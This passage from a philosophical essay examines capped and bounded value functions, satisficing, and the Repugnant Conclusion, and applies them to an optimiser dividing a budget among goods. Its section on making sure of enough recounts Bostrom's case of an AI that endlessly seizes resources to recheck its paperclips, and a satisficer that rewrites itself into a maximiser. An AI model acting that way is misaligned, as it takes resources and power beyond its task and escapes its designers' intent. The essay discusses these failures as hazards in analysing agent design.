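| ln(c·x₁) + ln x₂ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100(1 − e^(−c·x₁/10)) + 10 ln x₂ | 59.2 | 93.2 | 99.1 |

All four rows assume a budget of 100. They differ because a rise in c has two opposite effects on the marginal value of spending on pleasure, which is c·f′(c·x₁). Each unit of resources produces more pleasure, but there is also more pleasure already, so each extra unit of pleasure may add less value. The first effect is stronger for the straight line and for x^0.9, and the two cancel for the logarithm. For any bounded, concave function, the second effect is eventually stronger. The value gained between x/2 and x is at least (x/2)·f′(x), because the slope is lowest at the end. Since the function is bounded, this gain shrinks towards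 zero as x grows, and so do x·f′(x) and the marginal value of spending on the good.

In the bounded example, pleasure's share rises before it falls. Pleasure gets nothing when c = 0.01, because making it would take too many resources to be worthwhile. It gets 78 of the 100 units when c = 0.1, and its share falls only as c increases further.

Resources that would add little value to the bounded goods go to goods where they can add more. If one good has no limit, it can end up with nearly all the resources. Suppose that four goods can contribute at most 1 each, and that someone adds novelty as a fifth, worth only 0.001 a unit but with no limit. The first four can contribute at most 4 in total, so a little over 4,000 units of novelty would outweigh the loss of all of them.

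### The Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics has a well-known problem with the same structure. In 1984, Derek Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit pictured such a life as one of "muzak and potatoes". If an excellent life is worth 100 and a life barely worth living is worth 0.01, ten billion excellent lives have a total value of one trillion, and more than a hundred trillion of the poorer lives have a higher total.

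Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, treats the problem as a conflict between goods. The smaller society may have more culture, dignity and justice, but the larger one has more total utility, the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Adding culture and dignity to the list of goods isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because the total utility of a large enough population can outweigh them, as novelty did above.

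### Cowen's impossibility theorem

Cowen argues that no moral theory that ranks outcomes by weighing the values in them can satisfy all four of these axioms:

1. *Universal domain.* The theory can rank all outcomes against one another.
2. *The value of total utility.* An outcome with more total utility is better in at least one respect, though perhaps not overall.
3. *Value pluralism.* More than one value matters, and there is no single value of which enough can always make an outcome better, however the other values are distributed.
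4. *Non-vanishing value.* No value becomes negligible at the margin. A very large addition to it, with everything else held equal, always makes a significant difference.

The conflict appears when society A has far more culture and dignity than society B, and B keeps gaining utility while those levels stay fixed. By the first two axioms, A and B must be comparable at every step and the added utility must be relevant, so each addition raises B's score. If the score rises without limit, it eventually passes A's, and utility has outweighed everything else, contrary to value pluralism. If the score has a ceiling, it converges, because every rising sequence of real numbers with a ceiling converges. The additions then eventually contribute less than any given positive amount, contrary to the fourth axiom.

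For example, suppose culture and dignity put A ahead of B by 5, and B's utility can contribute at most 4. Then no amount of utility lets B catch up. But once B's utility contributes 3.99, any further increase, however large, adds at most 0.01, and a loss of culture worth 0.01 is enough to cancel it.

Bounding each good therefore gives up the fourth axiom. Cowen calls this capped utility, a term he also uses for functions that approach a ceiling without reaching it. He finds the fourth axiom less compelling than value pluralism. Without the fourth axiom, one value stops mattering at some margin, but without pluralism, one value can make all the others irrelevant.

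Value pluralism in Cowen's sense requires a bound, but the bound may be set too high. If total utility can contribute up to 10, and culture and dignity at most 1 each, enough utility still outweighs the complete loss of both. To prevent this when the value functions are added together, utility's maximum contribution must be no greater than the combined maximum of the other goods.

Logarithms are harder to classify, because Cowen states the fourth axiom in two ways that seem to conflict when applied to them. In one version, a value must never diminish towards nothing at the margin, and a logarithm does. In the other, enough of the value must always be able to outweigh an increment of something else, and a logarithm can. The theorem holds either way, since a bounded function fails both versions. Logarithms do violate value pluralism, however the fourth axiom is read, because they are unbounded.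 Even with the two logarithms that divided the budget equally at every level of efficiency, enough pleasure could make up for the loss of all but a trace of friendship. The optimiser never makes that exchange because its budget is too small, but Cowen's axioms apply to every pair of outcomes, including those outside the budget.

### Other ways out, and Cowen's doubts about caps

Cowen considers giving up each of the other axioms. Some theories, such as Kant's and Nozick's, give utility no weight, which violates the second. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and holds that only utility matters, so he gives up the third. Cowen calls rejecting universal domain a surrender, because people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant only if they think the two societies can be compared.

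Cowen also examines a less direct limit, in which large numbers of people with poor lives reduce some other value, such as dignity. Each new life then adds utility but subtracts dignity, and its net contribution shrinks towards zero. Cowen thinks this misdescribes people's intuition about the huge population. In his view, they think that lives of muzak and potatoes don't add up to much, not that they add up to a great benefit outweighed by an even greater loss of dignity. He thinks a plain cap expresses this intuition better.

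Even so, Cowen doubts that caps solve the general problem, and he constructs several cases meant to fall outside them. In the Conundrum of the Cure, everyone on Earth is about to die of a disease. Dialysis would give them all thirty more years barely worth living, while a cure would give two billion people thirty happy years, but the rest would die. A cap on the value of creating new people doesn't apply, since everyone already exists. In the Paradox of the Chairs, a windfall could give twenty million people fantastically happy lives or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable. If there are enough people, the chairs produce more total utility. A cap on the value of poor lives doesn't help here either, since everyone is well off.

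These cases count against caps that apply only to new people or only to poor lives. A cap on total utility differs because it also applies to the chairs, but if happiness is the only good at stake, it can't make the smaller total rank higher. The twenty million rank higher only if their lives contain some other good that the chairs lack, such as achievement or love. Similarly, a cap on total utility blocks the Repugnant Conclusion only because the smaller society has more culture or dignity. Someone who finds the conclusion repugnant for reasons of wellbeing alone needs another way to block it.

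### Limiting the comparisons instead of the value

Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, drops capped utility and tries to limit which outcomes a theory has to compare. He starts with a comparison to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. Cowen shows that the argument also works if heaven's value is finite. If an unbeliever's life is worth k and the probability that God exists is p, then belief has the higher expected value whenever heaven is worth more than k/p. With k = 100 and p = one in a million, a heaven worth just over 100 million is enough. If there is no limit on how good heaven can be, some finite value will be high enough no matter how small p is.

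The Repugnant Conclusion works the same way. The person making the argument first fixes how little a poor life is worth, then picks a population large enough for those lives to outweigh the alternative. The number is finite, but it can "act like infinity" because it is chosen last, from an unlimited range. Cowen thinks anyone suspicious of arguments from infinity should be suspicious of this procedure too.

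He therefore proposes setting a maximum population in advance. The Repugnant Conclusion may or may not then arise. For example, he compares fifty billion people at an average utility of 800 with forty trillion at 0.3. The smaller population has the higher total utility, 40 trillion compared with 12 trillion. If the maximum is forty trillion people, no population with an average utility below 1 can match the smaller population's total.

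Cowen prefers this to capped utility because he thinks adding another happy life should always count as an improvement, and its value shouldn't shrink as the population grows. With capped utility, discovering enough people on other planets would reduce the value of everyone on Earth almost to nothing.

But Cowen's proposal is sure to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if we assign poor lives a low enough value for the chosen maximum, and a larger maximum may require a lower value. Cowen defends this by arguing that the value of one life depends partly on how we would regard fifty billion lives like it, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this idea.

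The proposal also does little to restrain an optimiser. A budget already limits the possible outcomes, and every quantity in the first growth result was finite, yet friendship still fell to 10/c. Limiting the comparisons can block a proof that some vast population must be better, but an unlimited good can still crowd out the others within those limits.

### McLaughlin's challenge and the reply from moral uncertainty

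McLaughlin's *Getting on a different train* (2022) uses Cowen's theorem to criticize effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. He thinks effective altruists want values such as rights, family ties and personal projects to be able to restrain calculations of utility, but also want scale to matter, so that helping a million times as many people is never a negligible improvement. These amount to Cowen's third and fourth axioms, and a theory that can rank everything and gives weight to utility can't satisfy both.

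According to McLaughlin, William MacAskill answered Cowen on this point in an interview by appealing to moral uncertainty. MacAskill argued that someone whose moral view has absurd consequences should become less confident in it, give some weight to other views, and act on a compromise.

The compromise can have the same fault. Someone might be 99 per cent confident in a theory whose scores run from 0 to 100, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that is linear in total utility. If they average the two on a common scale, weighted by confidence, the bounded theory can make a difference of at most 99. Any difference of more than 9,900 on the linear scale then outweighs it, even though they have only 1 per cent confidence in the linear theory. This happens because averaging a bounded function with an unbounded one gives an unbounded function. McLaughlin notes that writers on moral uncertainty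 call this fanaticism, a word that philosophers also use for letting tiny chances of vast goods decide everything.

A commenter on the post objected that only some methods of compromise behave this way. *Variance voting*, for instance, rescales each theory's scores so that all theories' scores are equally spread out across the available options. If pleasure becomes a thousand times easier to make, a pleasure-only theory's scores all become a thousand times larger, and the rescaling cancels the change. McLaughlin replied that such methods avoid fanaticism only if they deny universal domain, and he doubted that variance voting could handle an unlimited set of options.

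For a finite set of options, the commenter seems to be right. Variance voting can rank them all, and Cowen's proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes that each outcome's score depends only on its own features. Under variance voting, adding a third option that nobody would choose can reverse the order of the first two.

McLaughlin would give up universal domain. On his view, as utility accumulates on one side, the two options eventually become incomparable, and people have to use judgement suited to the context. He is a little over 60 per cent confident that something like this is right. It may be a reasonable account of how people should think, but it gives an optimiser no instructions when the stakes are largest.

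### Putting one good first

A theory can also rank the goods instead of putting them on one scale. Under *lexical priority*, any amount of a higher good beats any amount of a lower one, and the lower good only breaks ties. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) explores this as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while still holding that more total wellbeing is better. He doubts that pleasure has diminishing value, for the same reason that some readers will object to counting the oyster's ten-millionth bask for less than its first.

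Nebel represents wellbeing as a pair of numbers, one for important goods, perhaps friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial goods such as mild sensory pleasure. Each number is still summed across a population, but populations are ranked first by their totals of important goods. Lives barely worth living contain only trivial goods, so no number of them can outweigh even one excellent life.

This stops pleasure from crowding out friendship but allows friendship to crowd out pleasure. If friendship costs 4 and pleasure 1, an optimiser with a budget of 100 makes 25 units of friendship and no pleasure. If friendship costs 4,000, it makes 0.025 units and still no pleasure. The linear optimiser would switch to pleasure if friendship were expensive enough. Cowen's value pluralism rules out lexical orderings because the top good always takes priority over the others.

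A cap on the higher good would help. Nebel suggests that some important goods may be all-or-nothing, such as being autonomous enough. Once everyone has enough autonomy, the optimiser could turn to their pleasure. But if it can also create people, and autonomy adds up across people without limit, it will put further resources into creating additional autonomous people.

Nebel rejects the simple lexical ordering as too extreme. He would prefer *weak superiority*, on which some number of excellent lives, say ten billion, is better than any number of mediocre lives, although a single excellent life need not be. But suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, the principle that unaffected people make no difference to which option is better, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as a million mediocre lives and one excellent life, which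 are in turn at least as good as two excellent lives. Repeating the argument shows that ten thousand trillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the claim that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones.

To avoid this, Nebel allows some populations to be incomparable. In his version, a large enough gain in important goods outweighs any loss of trivial goods, while a smaller gain outweighs only losses up to a limit proportional to the gain. For example, a gain of more than 10 units of friendship might outweigh any loss of pleasure, while a smaller gain outweighs up to about 100 units of pleasure for each unit of friendship. Five extra units of friendship would then be better than 400 extra units of pleasure, but neither better nor worse than 10,000.

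This makes individual trade-offs less extreme, but at scale an optimiser's choices are nearly the same as before. If each unit of friendship takes 4 units of resources, an optimiser with a budget of 10,000 could make 2,500 units of friendship. Any plan with fewer than 2,490 units of friendship is worse than that one, whatever else it contains. Pleasure can therefore get at most 40 units of resources, even with a budget of ten million. Nebel's view, like McLaughlin's, also depends on incomparability, and Nebel says in a footnote that he has since come to seriously doubt whether incomparable values are possible.

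## Does settling for enough of each good work better than maximising?

Satisficing resembles having a satiable value function, since both involve a point at which there is enough of a good, but an agent with a satiable function still maximises. If the value of pleasure stops rising at 10 units, an agent with 9.99 units will use any spare resources to get the last hundredth. A satisficer that counts 9 units as enough can accept 9.99, or exactly 9, and stop looking for more.

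### Aspiration levels

Economists traditionally describe a rational person as someone who knows the options, ranks the outcomes and works out which option does best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people make these calculations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a simpler procedure, now called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide to take any offer of 15,000 dollars or more. Offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse 16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer 25,000, and treating the two offers as equally acceptable can therefore be reasonable. Simon also notes that sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can approximate a utility function with steeply diminishing returns. In that case the satisficer and the maximiser agree about what is valuable, and satisficing gets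 most of it with less calculation. When Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, it cut the lines of play he had to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

Simon then extends the procedure to payoffs with several components. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, and may have no common scale for them. Simon gives each component its own aspiration level, kᵢ, and calls an outcome satisfactory if

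Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every component i,

where Vᵢ is what the outcome provides of that component. This rule needs no weights. A higher salary can't make up for an unbearable climate, because the job has to pass on both.

Simon's chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, even if there are others. Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another. If none is satisfactory, the chooser can search for new options or lower the aspiration levels. Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that these levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

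### Ten units of each good

Much depends on these additions, as the example of the four goods shows. Suppose an agent regards 10 units of each good as enough, and that one unit of pleasure, autonomy, knowledge or friendship takes 1, 2, 2 or 4 units of resources respectively. The smallest satisfactory allocation, (10, 10, 10, 10), takes 90 units of resources.

With a budget of 100, the agent has 10 to spare. It could leave the 10 unspent, or choose (20, 10, 10, 10), (10, 15, 10, 10), (10, 10, 10, 12.5) or any mixture of these. All of them pass, and the rule doesn't favour one over another. An agent that adds up capped value functions, each equal to the smaller of 10 and the amount of the good, is also indifferent, since all these allocations score 40. With a budget of a million, the rule permits anything from 10 units of friendship to almost 250,000.

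With a budget of 80, no allocation is satisfactory. A rule that only separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory allocations then treats having nearly enough of every good the same as having nothing, so the agent needs a further rule.

It might try to meet as many thresholds as possible. It can meet any three of the four, because even the three most expensive cost exactly 80. The cheapest way to meet three is to make (10, 10, 10, 0), which leaves 30 unspent. Spending the 30 on friendship would produce 7.5 units, which count for nothing because they fall short of 10. With a budget between 50 and 70, it could meet three thresholds only by leaving out friendship.

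Alternatively, the agent could minimise the total shortfall, making (10, 10, 10, 7.5) with a shortfall of 2.5. This is the same as maximising the sum of the capped functions, since the total shortfall is 40 minus that sum. This rule uses the spare 30 well, but it still cuts the good that uses the most budget per unit first, and with a budget of 50 it too leaves friendship at zero. Squaring each shortfall before adding them makes large shortfalls count for more, so the agent spreads the shortfall across the goods. The table gives the results, with the goods in the usual order.

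| What the agent does when nothing passes | Budget of 80 | Budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| meets as many thresholds as it can, as cheaply as it can | (10, 10, 10, 0) | (10, 10, 10, 0) |
| minimises the total shortfall | (10, 10, 10, 7.5) | (10, 10, 10, 0) |
| minimises the sum of squared shortfalls | (9.6, 9.2, 9.2, 8.4) | (8.4, 6.8, 6.8, 3.6) |
| minimises the largest shortfall | (8.9, 8.9, 8.9, 8.9) | (5.6, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6) |

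All four agents have the same threshold for enough, but they treat friendship very differently. When the budget is too small to reach every threshold, a good's protection depends on how the agent behaves below the threshold. Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls works because it gives each good a strictly concave value function up to 10 units, so the agent equalises marginal value per unit of cost. Minimising the largest shortfall protects friendship most, but it lets one very expensive good keep the amounts of all the others low. If friendship cost 4,000 a unit, an agent with a budget of 80 would make about 0.02 units of each good.

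An agent can also deal with a budget of 80 by lowering its aspiration levels, which raises the same question. If it lowers all four levels in proportion, it ends up with 8.9 units of each good. If it lowers only the level that is hard to reach, friendship drops to 7.5 units. If the cost of friendship then doubled, its level would fall again, to 3.75. An agent that adjusts each level separately will come to want less of the expensive goods and more of the cheap ones, so what it counts as enough depends on prices, much as the linear optimiser's plans did.

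If the levels for all four goods rise together, the goods stay in balance. With a budget of a million, each level could rise to about 111,000 units. But the agent is then no longer content with a modest amount of each good. Simon notes that moving levels tend to leave close to one satisfactory option. An agent that raises its levels until only one allocation meets them is maximising the smallest of the four amounts.

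### Slote's case for enough, and Bradley's objection

Simon's reasons for satisficing concern limited knowledge and computing power, so they apply less to a very capable agent. The philosopher Michael Slote gave a different kind of reason in 1984. Consequentialists judge acts by their results and have usually held that the right act is the one with the best results, but Slote thought that good enough results could suffice. In one of his examples, a hotel manager gives a stranded family a free room, choosing the first decent one on the list without checking whether a better one is available. Nobody would say the manager acted wrongly. Slote also thought that someone could reasonably turn down a snack they would enjoy because they are fine as they are.

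Slote's snacker admits that the snack would make the afternoon slightly better, whereas someone with a satiable value function would say that it adds nothing. Satisficing therefore appeals to people who believe that more is always better but not always morally required. Charity is the usual example. In *Satisficing*, Turri observes that, on the common-sense view, giving fifty per cent for relief is clearly better than giving five per cent but isn't required, and concludes that this view seems to imply satisficing.

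Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, replies that the permission goes too far. He formulates several versions of the view and argues that every one allows an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose the family were already on their way to the best room, and the manager, for no reason, locked it and sent them to a merely decent one. That would be much harder to justify than not looking for a better room, even though the family ends up with a good enough room in both cases.

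Setting a separate threshold for each good reduces the damage. Suppose the world will contain 40 units of each of the four goods unless an agent chooses to destroy some of them. If 40 units in total are enough, the agent may destroy all the autonomy, knowledge and friendship and leave (40, 0, 0, 0). If it needs at least 10 units of each good, it must leave at least (10, 10, 10, 10). This is much better, but the agent may still destroy three quarters of each good for no reason.

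In other cases, separate thresholds turn the permission into a requirement. A world with 9 units of pleasure and 1,000 of each of the other goods fails on pleasure, while a world with 10 units of every good passes. If those are the only two options, the agent must give up 990 units each of autonomy, knowledge and friendship for one unit of pleasure.

Satiable functions have both problems. With a cap of 10 on each good, the agent that could press the button is indifferent between 40 units of each good and 10. The agent also prefers (10, 10, 10, 10), which scores 40, to the world with 9 units of pleasure, which scores 39. A defender of caps can deny that the button destroys anything good, but Slote can't, because he grants that the outcome with more of each good is better. A bounded function that never stops rising avoids both results. If each good is valued at 1 − e^(−x/10), the world with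 9 units of pleasure scores 3.59 and (10, 10, 10, 10) scores only 2.53.

### Allowing less only for a reason

Defenders of satisficing have mostly tried to restrict when a merely good enough outcome is permissible. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, accepts that it is a mistake to permit such outcomes without further conditions. Following earlier work by Turri, he holds that a worse outcome should be permissible only if there is a good reason to allow it. Avoiding a personal sacrifice is the natural candidate, since the view was supposed to keep morality from demanding too much. But not just any sacrifice can be enough. If saving oneself a short walk counted as a good reason, a person would be permitted to destroy the 30 surplus units of each good to avoid one. Bradley argues that existing attempts to add sacrifice to the view fail.

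Chappell instead limits how much willpower morality can require. Roughly, a person must do at least as much good as they could with that much effort. Pressing the button takes no less willpower than leaving it alone, so the person may not press it. Chappell draws on a theory of blameworthiness to say how much effort is enough. One problem is that this view seems to permit someone to kill a rival if refraining would take extraordinary willpower.

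In *Deontic pluralism* (2019), Chappell argues that satisficing and maximising needn't conflict, because they can apply to different questions. He accepts a maximising account of what a person has most reason to do and a satisficing account of what they are obliged to do. Giving five per cent might then fulfil a person's obligations even though they have more reason to give fifty.

Willpower satisficing, the most promising defence of satisficing for people, permits a worse outcome only where acting well is hard for somebody. An optimiser that divides a budget between goods makes no sacrifice and needs no willpower to move a unit from pleasure to friendship, so on this view it must maximise by choosing the best allocation.

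Another repair keeps the thresholds and adds a rule for choosing among the allocations that meet them. The weakest version forbids an allocation if the agent could have more of one good without having less of any other. This rule prevents the agent from destroying the surplus for nothing, but still allows it to trade (40, 40, 40, 40) for (41, 10, 10, 10), because the second has one more unit of pleasure.

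A stronger version picks the satisfactory allocation with the highest overall value. If value is linear, an agent with a budget of a million makes 999,920 units of pleasure and the minimum 10 of each other good. Unlike the floor that a logarithm gave friendship when pleasure had no limit, these minimums don't fall as pleasure becomes easier to make. But almost everything above them goes to pleasure. An agent that puts the minimums first would also still give up 990 units of three goods to bring pleasure from 9 to 10.

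### Making sure of enough

So far the agent has known exactly what its plans will produce. If it is uncertain, it might maximise the probability of meeting every threshold. This is the same as maximising expected value when an outcome with enough of every good is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why such an agent might never stop. Suppose someone tells a powerful AI to make a million paperclips and then halt. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected value than halting. The agent might then keep taking resources to support a goal that looked modest, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

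The same thing can happen with four goods. Suppose an agent with a budget of a million has spent 90 on 10 units of each good, and sees a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted or that something will go wrong. Each further 1,000 units spent on checks and reserves halves that chance. After 10,000 units the chance is about one in 100,000, and the next 1,000 units will still halve it. Since nothing above the thresholds has any value, the agent has no better use for its resources than more checking, and it spends the whole million.

 

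*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the over-verification problem. It suggests that people avoid the problem partly because they have several aims, and endless checking on one would take time from the others. Having several aims doesn't help if all of them are satiable. In the essay's example, an AI wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch, and once it has all three it can still use the Earth's resources to check that none is a fake. Adding a good whose value keeps rising would give the agent something better to do than check, but that good could absorb the resources instead.

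The essay's own remedy is a time limit. If an agent's task is to deliver milk within ten minutes, it has either succeeded or failed by the deadline, and checking afterwards can't change the result. The essay argues that this also works for yearly targets, because seizing the planet to recount this year's paperclips might provoke resistance and endanger next year's. That reason weakens as the agent gets better at overcoming resistance. Deadlines also suit deliveries better than goods such as friendship or autonomy, which people want to last.

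A limit on value discourages some extreme measures. An agent that is already 99.9 per cent sure of having enough can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it will refuse any drastic plan with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. An agent with an unbounded value function might accept the same plan with a much higher chance of failure. But the bounded agent has no objection to a drastic plan that is safe for its own goals, however much the plan harms things outside them.

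A satisficer in the strict sense also decides what probability of getting enough is acceptable. Simon's original rule doesn't work here, because it requires an option whose every possible outcome is satisfactory, and an agent that never rules out a mistake will find no such option. If a 99 per cent chance of enough is acceptable, the agent with a budget of a million can stop after spending 90. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* makes the same distinction with paperclips. A satisficer content with a certain level of utility is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it will count its paperclips obsessively, whereas a satisficer content with an expected utility of 9 can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten.

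The threshold for enough of a good has to apply to the probability of having that amount, rather than to the expected amount. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units of friendship and a 99 per cent chance of none has an expected amount of 10 units, so it would meet a threshold of 10 expected units. Requiring a high probability of at least 10 units would rule it out.

Even with the right threshold, satisficing removes the agent's reason to go further but doesn't forbid it from doing so. A plan that spends the million on checking also passes, because it has at least a 99 per cent chance of success. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent able to modify itself could reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, and the rule doesn't forbid that either. If the agent takes the first satisfactory plan it finds, its behaviour depends on the order of its search.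 It may never consider an extreme plan if it starts with small changes to ordinary ones, but it will find the extreme plan first if it starts by asking which plan is most certain to succeed.

Searching through whole plans may not even be feasible. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which describes a research programme on agents that try to meet aspirations, notes that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of possible states. The programme's working hypothesis is that an agent can instead set and update its aspirations one decision at a time.

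A designer could also add an upper limit and ask for between 10 and 12 units of each good, as in some experiments that give learning systems target ranges. The agent then has a reason not to overshoot. But if the world would contain 40 units of friendship without the agent's help, the agent also has a reason to get rid of 28 of them. Bradley complained that satisficers were allowed to remove goods in this way, and the upper limit requires the agent to do so.

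## What follows if each moral ideal can add only so much?

The philosopher Larry Temkin considers the claim that there is a limit to how much any one moral ideal can add to the goodness of an outcome. This is a claim about value itself, whereas a satisficer can stop at enough of a good and still accept that more would be better. A moral ideal is a respect in which a whole outcome can be good, such as equality, freedom or utility (everyone's wellbeing added together). Equality is a pattern in how much different people have, so an optimiser can't produce it unit by unit, as it produced pleasure and friendship in the earlier examples. A change that raises utility can therefore lower equality, and some of the hardest cases for caps depend on this.

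### The standard model and the capped model

In chapter 10 of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin contrasts two ways of scoring outcomes. On the *standard model*, each ideal gets a score with no upper limit, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total. Michael Da Silva, a philosopher who has tried to fill in the details of Temkin's alternative, adds that on the standard model utility is valuable in itself and counts equally whoever enjoys it. Because scores have no upper limit, enough extra utility can make up for the complete loss of every other ideal.

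On the *capped model*, each ideal has a maximum score. Temkin compares this to the old scoring system in gymnastics, where the highest mark in each event was 10, so the best possible total over four events was 40. A gymnast who was superb on the beam but fell in the other three events couldn't make up the difference by being even better on the beam. Temkin also uses four ideals in his illustrations, but the number is arbitrary.

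Suppose utility can add at most 50 to an outcome, equality 30, freedom 20 and achievement 20. A fairly good world might score 40, 24, 16 and 15, for a total of 95. A world with unlimited utility and nothing else would score 50. In the fairly good world, utility's score can rise by only 10, so no increase in wellbeing can justify losses totaling more than 10 in the other three ideals.

Gymnastics has since changed its rules, as Temkin acknowledges. Ellenberg (2008) defended the new system, which abolished the perfect 10 and made artistry less important than combining difficult moves. Execution still has a maximum score, but difficulty doesn't. Gymnasts therefore always have a reason to attempt something harder, and a critic quoted in Nautilus complains that the open-ended system puts the goal too far out of reach. Someone could take the new rules as evidence that not every component needs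 a cap, but they also illustrate how an uncapped component can make the others less important.

### Limits on kinds of wellbeing

Temkin also applies limits within a single ideal. He thinks unlimited gains in one type of utility, such as the taste of cheeseburgers, shouldn't automatically outweigh greater losses in another, such as love. If the pleasures of taste can contribute at most 5 of utility's 50 points, no number of cheeseburgers can compensate for a loss of love worth more than 5 points.

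Unlike Cowen's single cap on utility, separate limits on each kind of wellbeing can block the Repugnant Conclusion even for someone who objects to it on grounds of wellbeing alone. If lives of muzak and potatoes contain only a kind of wellbeing that can add at most 5, and the love and understanding in ten billion excellent lives add 30, the larger population will be worse however large it is. This works only if the excellent lives contain a different kind of wellbeing. If they contain only more of the same mild pleasure, a large enough population of muzak and potatoes lives will match them.

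### The judgements behind the limits

Temkin's main reason for taking caps seriously is that people sometimes refuse to let numbers outweigh quality. Kraut, in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, gives one of his examples: fifty cases of severe psychosis would be worse than practically any number of slight colds. Temkin (2014), in an article also called *Rethinking the Good*, describes asking an audience of about forty to compare two very long lives. One contained fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person would afterwards forget. The other contained no torture but sixteen bites a month. All but one of the audience preferred the extra bite, however long the two lives lasted. Temkin has put such questions to thousands of people and estimates that well over 95 per cent answer this way. (Limits on how bad something can be raise problems of their own,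 which come later.)

Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, is less confident in these judgements. He points to psychological research in which people undervalue saving large numbers from harm. Michael Huemer similarly argues that people judge outcomes partly by how strongly they feel about them, and that feelings have an upper limit. Even if a billion years of pain is a thousand times worse than a million years, nobody feels a thousand times more horror at it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that the intuition against it may be distorted in several ways. His explanation about feelings doesn't prove that value has no ceiling, but Temkin's audiences would give the same answers whether value or only feeling had one, so a show of hands can't settle whether value does.

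The judgements also conflict with another that Temkin finds just as compelling, that when two benefits differ only slightly in size, it seems better to give the smaller one to many more people. In the sequence Voorhoeve sets out, an agent could cure one young person of a terminal illness, or a larger number of people of something slightly less harmful, such as quadriplegia. Each later option cures many more people of a slightly milder condition, until the last cures a vast number of headaches. Each option seems better than the one before it, yet saving the young person's life seems better than curing any number of headaches.

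These judgements can't all be true if "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever one option beats another, it also beats everything that the other beats. Temkin uses such sequences to show that people must give up some principle that seems obvious, but he leaves open which one.

On the capped model, one of the steps must fail. The model ranks outcomes by total score, so its ranking is transitive. If enough cures of quadriplegia outweighed one life, enough cures of the next condition outweighed those, and so on down to headaches, then enough headache cures would outweigh the life. The caps rule that out, so somewhere in the sequence there must be a number of cures for one condition that no number of cures for the next, very slightly milder condition can outweigh. For instance, curing a thousand ten-hour migraines might be better than curing any number of nine-hour ones. This is hard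 to believe, but anyone who adopts caps to respect intuitions about headaches has to accept something like it.

Voorhoeve describes a view that protects the young person without capping anything. Everyone who could be helped has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it, and the agent should satisfy the claims that count and have the greatest total strength. Suppose an agent can save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. The agent should help the 10,000, because the billions' claims are too weak to count when a life is at stake. If the life couldn't be saved, the agent might have to help the billions instead. The billionth slight impairment matters as much as the first, so people can refuse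 to trade a life for headaches without believing that the value of curing headaches has a limit. A drawback is that the choice between the 10,000 and the billions depends on whether the agent could save the life instead.

### Hurka on balance and population

Thomas Hurka's work supports value functions that flatten, without relying on judgements about torture and headaches. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, discusses a "balancing" structure, in which a good counts for more, relative to another, when a person has had less of it. For someone with much more pleasure than knowledge, a little extra knowledge is worth more than a large increase in pleasure.

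In earlier work, Hurka illustrated this idea with economists' indifference curves, each of which joins combinations that are equally good. Adding the logarithms of the amounts of each good gives curves of the right shape. A person with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of knowledge could then give up 50 units of pleasure for a second unit of knowledge and be no worse off. With 50 units of each, another unit of knowledge would be worth only about 1 unit of pleasure.

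One worry is that this favours dabblers. Hurka replies that the value of balance is not the only consideration, because pursuing it sometimes has practical drawbacks, as it would for a musician who took up a new instrument every year. He concludes that the best life for most people involves specialising in one or a few goods, but only moderately.

Hurka concedes that an immense amount of pleasure could in theory make a life ideal even if it contained no knowledge. His argument therefore supports diminishing returns but not a cap. He says that in practice the best life available to most people will contain a mixture of goods. However, an optimiser with far larger resources might be able to provide that much pleasure.

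In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) applied diminishing value to the number of people. Many people think population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on those already alive. A simple theory of this type multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling. The theory behaves like the total principle, which ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing, when there are few people, and like the average principle when there are very many. No number of lives barely worth living can then outweigh ten billion excellent ones, if average wellbeing falls far enough.

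This ceiling applies only to the number of people. Doubling everyone's wellbeing still doubles the value of the world, however large the population. Under Temkin's cap, by contrast, once a huge population has brought utility close to its maximum, making all those people much happier adds almost nothing.

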